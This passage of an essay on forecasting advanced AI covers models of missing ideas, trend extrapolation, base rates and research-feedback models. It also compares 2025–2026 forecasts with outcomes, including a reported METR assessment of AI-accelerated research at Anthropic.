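Now suppose advanced AI requires ten smaller ideas, and researchers find two a year on average. The average wait is still 5 years, but the standard deviation is 1.6 years, because short and long waits for individual ideas partly cancel out. In general, if ideas arrive at a rate of *r* a year, the average wait for *n* ideas is *n*/*r* years, with a standard deviation of √*n*/*r*.

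The last two rows of the table show what happens if AI doubles the rate of discovery after two years.

| What is missing | Average wait | Standard deviation | Chance within 1 year | Chance of over 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One idea | 5.0 years | 5.0 | 18% | 14% |
| Ten ideas | 5.0 years | 1.6 | 1 in 20,000 | 0.5% |
| One idea, with AI's help from year 2 | 3.3 years | 2.7 | 18% | 3% |
| Ten ideas, with AI's help from year 2 | 3.5 years | 0.8 | 1 in 20,000 | Under 1 in a million |

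AI's help reduces the average wait by a similar amount whether one idea is missing or ten. If one is missing, the help mostly eliminates very long waits, and there is a one in three chance that someone finds the idea before the help begins. If ten are missing, almost the whole range of dates moves earlier.

Forecasters can also learn more along the way if many ideas are missing than if only one is. If researchers have found six of the ten ideas in three years, a forecaster should expect to wait two more years for the rest. If they have spent three years looking for a single idea without finding it, the forecaster should still expect to wait five more years, provided that the assumed rate of discovery was right. In practice, a long failure also suggests that the idea is harder to find than people thought.

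A feedback cycle causes a different problem, because early progress is slower than later progress. Suppose the first of ten ideas takes 1.12 years on average, and each idea speeds up research so that the next takes 20% less time. The average total is again 5 years, but the first three ideas take 2.7 years. A forecaster who extended that pace would expect the tenth idea after about 9 years, almost twice the true average.

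Forecasters rarely know how many ideas are missing. Suppose a forecaster gives equal odds to one and ten, and expects a five-year wait in either case. If human-level AI hasn't arrived after eight years, and the forecaster has no other evidence, they should raise the chance that only one idea was missing to 82%. They should then expect to wait another 4.3 years, nearly as long as at the start. A forecast can therefore reasonably give a high chance of success soon and still include dates decades away.

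### Extending a trend

A trend in AI performance already includes the effects of past breakthroughs, so extending it works only if breakthroughs keep arriving as often as before. Suppose a score rises by 10 points a year through ordinary work, and by another 20 points with each breakthrough, which happens once every four years on average. The long-run trend is 15 points a year, so a goal 60 points away seems to be four years off. Reaching that goal would take six years without another breakthrough, and two years if two came quickly.

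Choosing which trend to extend is also hard, because several of the curves Epoch AI fitted to AI's progress match past data about equally well but give different forecasts.

Forecasters also have to decide what level of performance counts as success. The AI Futures Project, the research group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts when an "automated coder" will arrive, meaning an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) bases its forecasts on the length of the software tasks that AI can complete. Daniel Kokotajlo's median date moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 between January and April, after he reduced the estimated doubling time of task length from 5.5 months to 4 and the task length required for an automated coder from three years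 to one.

Such dates are sensitive to the assumed doubling time. Going from three-hour tasks to tasks that take a working year of 2,000 hours requires 9.4 doublings, which would take 4.3 years at 5.5 months per doubling, or 3.1 years at 4 months. Requiring tasks that take three working years would add about six months at the faster rate.

Trends in test scores may also be a poor guide to real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares forecasts with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. From June to October 2026, the length of real tasks at OpenAI that AI could complete with 80% success grew much more slowly than the *AI 2027* scenario or an extension of METR's trend predicted. If the same gap exists in AI research, test scores will make the automation of that research seem closer than it is.

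### Counting the missing ideas

The Median Group, a research organisation, tried to forecast ideas directly in a 2018 model. Its researchers listed major technical insights in AI's history, and users guess what percentage of the necessary insights people have already found. *New version of the Median Group's interactive AI timelines model* quotes the model's main assumption, that progress depends on accumulating insights that improve AI without requiring more resources.

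The answer depends heavily on the user's guess. Suppose researchers have found 100 insights and find four more each year.

| Share of insights already found | Insights still missing | Expected wait |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 25 years |
| 80% | 25 | 6 years |
| 90% | 11 | 3 years |

In the simplest forecast based on counting insights, each new insight brings advanced AI only three months closer, so the Transformer counts the same as a small improvement. A method that made all later research twice as fast would halve the remaining wait, but forecasters couldn't predict such a method from a count of past insights.

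Separating ideas from computing power makes the model clearer but less realistic. The idea behind the Transformer dates from 2017, but its benefit kept growing for years as companies bought more compute.

### Starting from base rates

In a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, Tom Davidson asks what people should believe about artificial general intelligence (AGI) if all they know is that researchers haven't yet built it, how long those researchers have tried, and how much effort and compute they have used. AGI here means AI with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities. Davidson bases his starting estimate on the record of other ambitious research goals and avoids guessing how much of the work is done.

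The simplest version of this method treats each year as one attempt. Suppose the chance of success in the first year of AI research, 1956, was 1 in 300. After *n* failed years, the chance for the next year becomes 1 in (300 + *n*), because each failure suggests that the problem is harder. After 64 failures it is 1 in 364, which implies about a 4% chance of success over the next 16 years. Starting from 1 in 100 would give 9%.

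Counting attempts by research effort or compute instead of years raises the estimated chance of AGI, because effort and compute were growing quickly. Davidson's central estimate was an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 (range 1% to 18%) and a 20% chance by 2100 (range 5% to 35%).

Breakthroughs such as reasoning models can affect this estimate only indirectly, by attracting more researchers and money. A single impressive result is therefore unlikely to distort the estimate, but the method also leaves out strong evidence that AI is getting close to human ability. Davidson intended the figures as a starting point for people to revise using other evidence, and the progress since 2021 should have changed them a great deal.

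### Modelling the research cycle

Other models try to represent how better AI speeds up AI research. One builds on a 2020 forecast by Ajeya Cotra, who used comparisons with the human brain and evolution to estimate how much computation it would take to train human-level AI, and then when companies could afford it. According to a review by Epoch AI, her model gave an 8% chance by 2030 and 47% by 2050. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that Davidson's 2023 version, which allowed AI to speed up its own development, moved the median date from 2053 to 2043.

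By August 2026, the AI Futures Project preferred to forecast when an automated coder would arrive by using how much AI speeds up programmers. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) explains a simple version. If programmers work twice as fast with AI, the additional speed is 1. Suppose this additional speed doubles every five months, and an automated coder requires programmers to work 20 times as fast, an additional speed of 19. Getting from 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

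The next table changes one of these three numbers at a time, using other estimates that Lifland and his co-authors discuss.

| Assumption | Date of automated coder |
|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's estimates | May 2028 |
| Additional speed doubles every 3.6 months | November 2027 |
| Programmers are already 4 times as fast | September 2027 |
| Programmers are only 1.04 times as fast | Spring 2030 |
| An automated coder requires a 32-fold speed-up | September 2028 |

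A breakthrough that doubled programmers' current speed would bring the date forward by eight months. One that permanently shortened the doubling time could matter more. The simple model only extrapolates the effects of past breakthroughs, so it can't predict either kind.

The full AI Futures Model adds feedback, including AI's growing ability to choose which experiments are worth running. The August version also takes into account that companies must train a new model before they can benefit from some improvements, which makes very fast acceleration less likely.

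The project also based the date on task length and on company revenue, and both gave dates similar to the one from programmers' speed. Its authors found this somewhat encouraging, but their own judgements still differed greatly. Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder was November 2027, Brendan Halstead's was January 2029 and Eli Lifland's was January 2030. Lifland also gave a 10% chance that it would come after October 2070.

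### How one report changed the forecasts

In November 2026, new evidence about the feedback cycle moved these dates much closer. Four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal research, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the estimate from benchmark scores as 1.9 times the rate before October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

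Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses of the scores gave a speed-up of between 1.1 and 2.9 times, and that including other companies' models gave 1.4 times. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, interpreted this as a 1.7-fold increase in the pace of progress due to AI. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November. All the authors now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. That milestone is roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the best human researchers without AI.

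They reached this conclusion partly by running their model many times with different assumptions and keeping only the runs that matched the 1.7-fold estimate for November. The median date in those runs was February 2027. The dates were later when runs also had to match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026, because feedback then seemed to be growing more slowly than in most of the runs that matched only the November estimate. Simpler methods gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

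The February date calls for particular caution. When something happens that the model gave a very low probability, feedback may be unusually strong, or the model may leave out another cause. Keeping only the runs that match the outcome favours strong feedback, since little else in the model can produce the speed-up. The project team was still looking for the reason its model had been wrong.

*I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) proposes more compute for experiments as one such cause. METR was confident that training compute had not started growing faster, but companies also use compute to test ideas. If Anthropic had greatly increased its compute for experiments, progress could have sped up without strong feedback from AI.

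Tadepalli also objects that faster AI research doesn't show how soon AI will surpass experts in other fields. Lifland and colleagues gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. That forecast depends on AI researchers overcoming any shortage of data or experience outside their own field, and METR's findings provide little evidence on whether they can.

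It's also unclear whether the change at Anthropic is a one-time jump or a change in the growth rate. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* notes that the company's public models could fit a single jump with the release of Claude Mythos, followed by growth at the old rate. Including unreleased models makes a faster growth rate more plausible, so outsiders who looked only at public models could have reached the wrong conclusion.

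### How accurate have forecasts been?

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters, who have the best records of predicting world events, and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

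| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of tasks AI completes with 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
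| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for the two benchmarks were higher than most other people's. The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a famous open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. According to Inc. Russia, a business magazine, a mathematician working with Claude proved one of these, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026, and the proof passed independent computer checks.

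These errors are not fully independent, because faster progress in AI affects all four measures. Forecasters did better on slower-moving parts of the economy, where most correctly expected AI to have little effect on employment or total output by now.

Some forecasts were too fast as well. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress had moved at about 65% of the pace predicted in the *AI 2027* scenario, an estimate they later raised to 75%. For example, the scenario predicted that the best AI would score 85% on a programming benchmark by mid-2025, but the actual score was 74.5%. By August 2026, the project put the overall pace at 70% to 90% of the prediction. *AI 2027* was still among the more accurate forecasts, because most others had predicted much slower progress.

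### What did forecasters miss?

The errors in 2025 mostly did not come from an unknown idea. Reasoning models were already well known when Todd made his benchmark forecasts in August 2025. He explains that it was still unclear in early 2025 whether the faster trend would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one.

He also misread how scores grow. If a score doubles at each step, it rises from 2% to 4% and then to 8%, but someone who adds another two percentage points expects 6%. The error grows with every doubling.

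Feedback from AI also explains little of the first year's error. Scores on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro both passed Todd's end-of-2026 forecasts a year early. METR dates the acceleration at Anthropic from October 2025 and thinks that factors other than AI probably influenced its start. AI assistance could explain more of the later rise on FrontierMath, from 40% to 94%.

The evidence on spending is mixed. Lifland and Kokotajlo found that compute had grown about as fast as *AI 2027* predicted, except perhaps for the largest training run. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl attribute the gains of 2025 to reasoning models and note that these gains came largely without larger training runs. But companies were rapidly increasing the small share of compute they used for reasoning training, so spending could have contributed to the gains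 even if total compute grew as expected.

The best explanation for the early errors is therefore that forecasters underestimated how far a known idea would go with more investment. For 2026, feedback is a plausible additional cause, but nobody outside the companies can yet tell its effect apart from the effect of running more experiments.

### Forecasts at the end of 2026

In November, DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg raised his estimate of the chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028 from 50% to 65%, according to Inc. Russia. The change followed a series of scientific results that included the Riemann proof. Legg uses the term for an AI that can do the mental tasks most people can do, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. He expected AI with the full range of human abilities, including inventing scientific theories, to follow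 three to six years later.

Legg had given the 50% figure since 2011. IT之家, a Chinese technology site, reported in 2023 that he based it on exponential growth in computing power and data. He therefore assumed that researchers would find the necessary methods as these resources grew, without predicting a particular breakthrough.

His co-founder Demis Hassabis expects AGI in 2028 or 2029. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* lists several problems he said in April were still unsolved, including learning from new experience, memory and reliable reasoning. His forecast makes sense if researchers can solve a few known problems quickly, but would be too early if one of them requires an idea nobody is close to finding.

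| Forecaster | Event | Date | Assumption about ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg | AI that can do most people's mental tasks | 65% before 2028 | Growth in compute and data will lead to the necessary methods |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI that replaces the best human AI researchers | Likely in 2027 | AI will soon choose good experiments itself |
| Hassabis | AGI | 2028 or 2029 | Researchers will solve a few known problems |
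| Patel | AI as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 | AI's success in mathematics will extend to AI research |
| Tadepalli | Superintelligence | Unlikely in 2027 | Faster AI research may not carry over to other fields |

The forecasters are dating different events, so they disagree less than they appear to. For example, Legg could be right that minimal AGI will arrive before 2028 even if Tadepalli is right that superintelligence won't arrive in 2027. They disagree more clearly about whether AI that is good at research can quickly produce everything else.

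Many of these forecasts also depend on the same evidence. *Quickly, There's No Time*, which puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, asks why so many people changed their views after the METR report when AI companies had already described similar progress. Several forecasters changing their forecasts in the same direction after one report is much weaker evidence than several independent studies reaching the same conclusion.

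### Which breakthroughs would give warning?

A feedback cycle that strengthens gradually should produce measurable warning signs. The most useful are how quickly training becomes more efficient, how companies divide their research budgets, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. Cunningham and colleagues identify these as the biggest unknowns that company data could resolve. A rising share of advances from AI would matter most if progress also sped up without a larger budget for experiments.

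OpenAI has proposed perplexity as another measure, and *AI #197* reports that the company published the perplexity of its base models over time. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so if it falls faster, that could reveal faster progress before those models become finished products. But perplexity also falls when a company spends more on training, so outsiders would need to know the training compute to tell how much of the fall came from better methods.

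Even a visible warning can reach the public late. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. METR published the review in November, almost four months after that date.

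Anthropic also removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative from the public version of the main report. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that co-founder Sam McCandlish said publishing it could help other developers go faster. This concern is reasonable, but without the evidence, other researchers can't check whether feedback or something else caused the acceleration. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) adds that companies still decide how much access outside evaluators get.

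Forecasters can anticipate a cascade when they know which parts are missing. For example, before reasoning training worked, researchers could have tracked how often ordinary language models solved hard problems by chance, because the training needs some successful attempts to reinforce. Partial progress on memory or learning from experience could provide similar warning now. Forecasters would still have to guess how good each part must be before the parts work together.

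Performance trends may give no warning of a breakthrough that depends on a single missing idea, because nothing improves until someone finds it. Forecasters can estimate how large the idea's effect might be from how much compute companies could use to apply it, but this doesn't show when someone will find it. In the example with one missing idea, the chance of finding it during the next year is 18% both at the start and after ten years without success.
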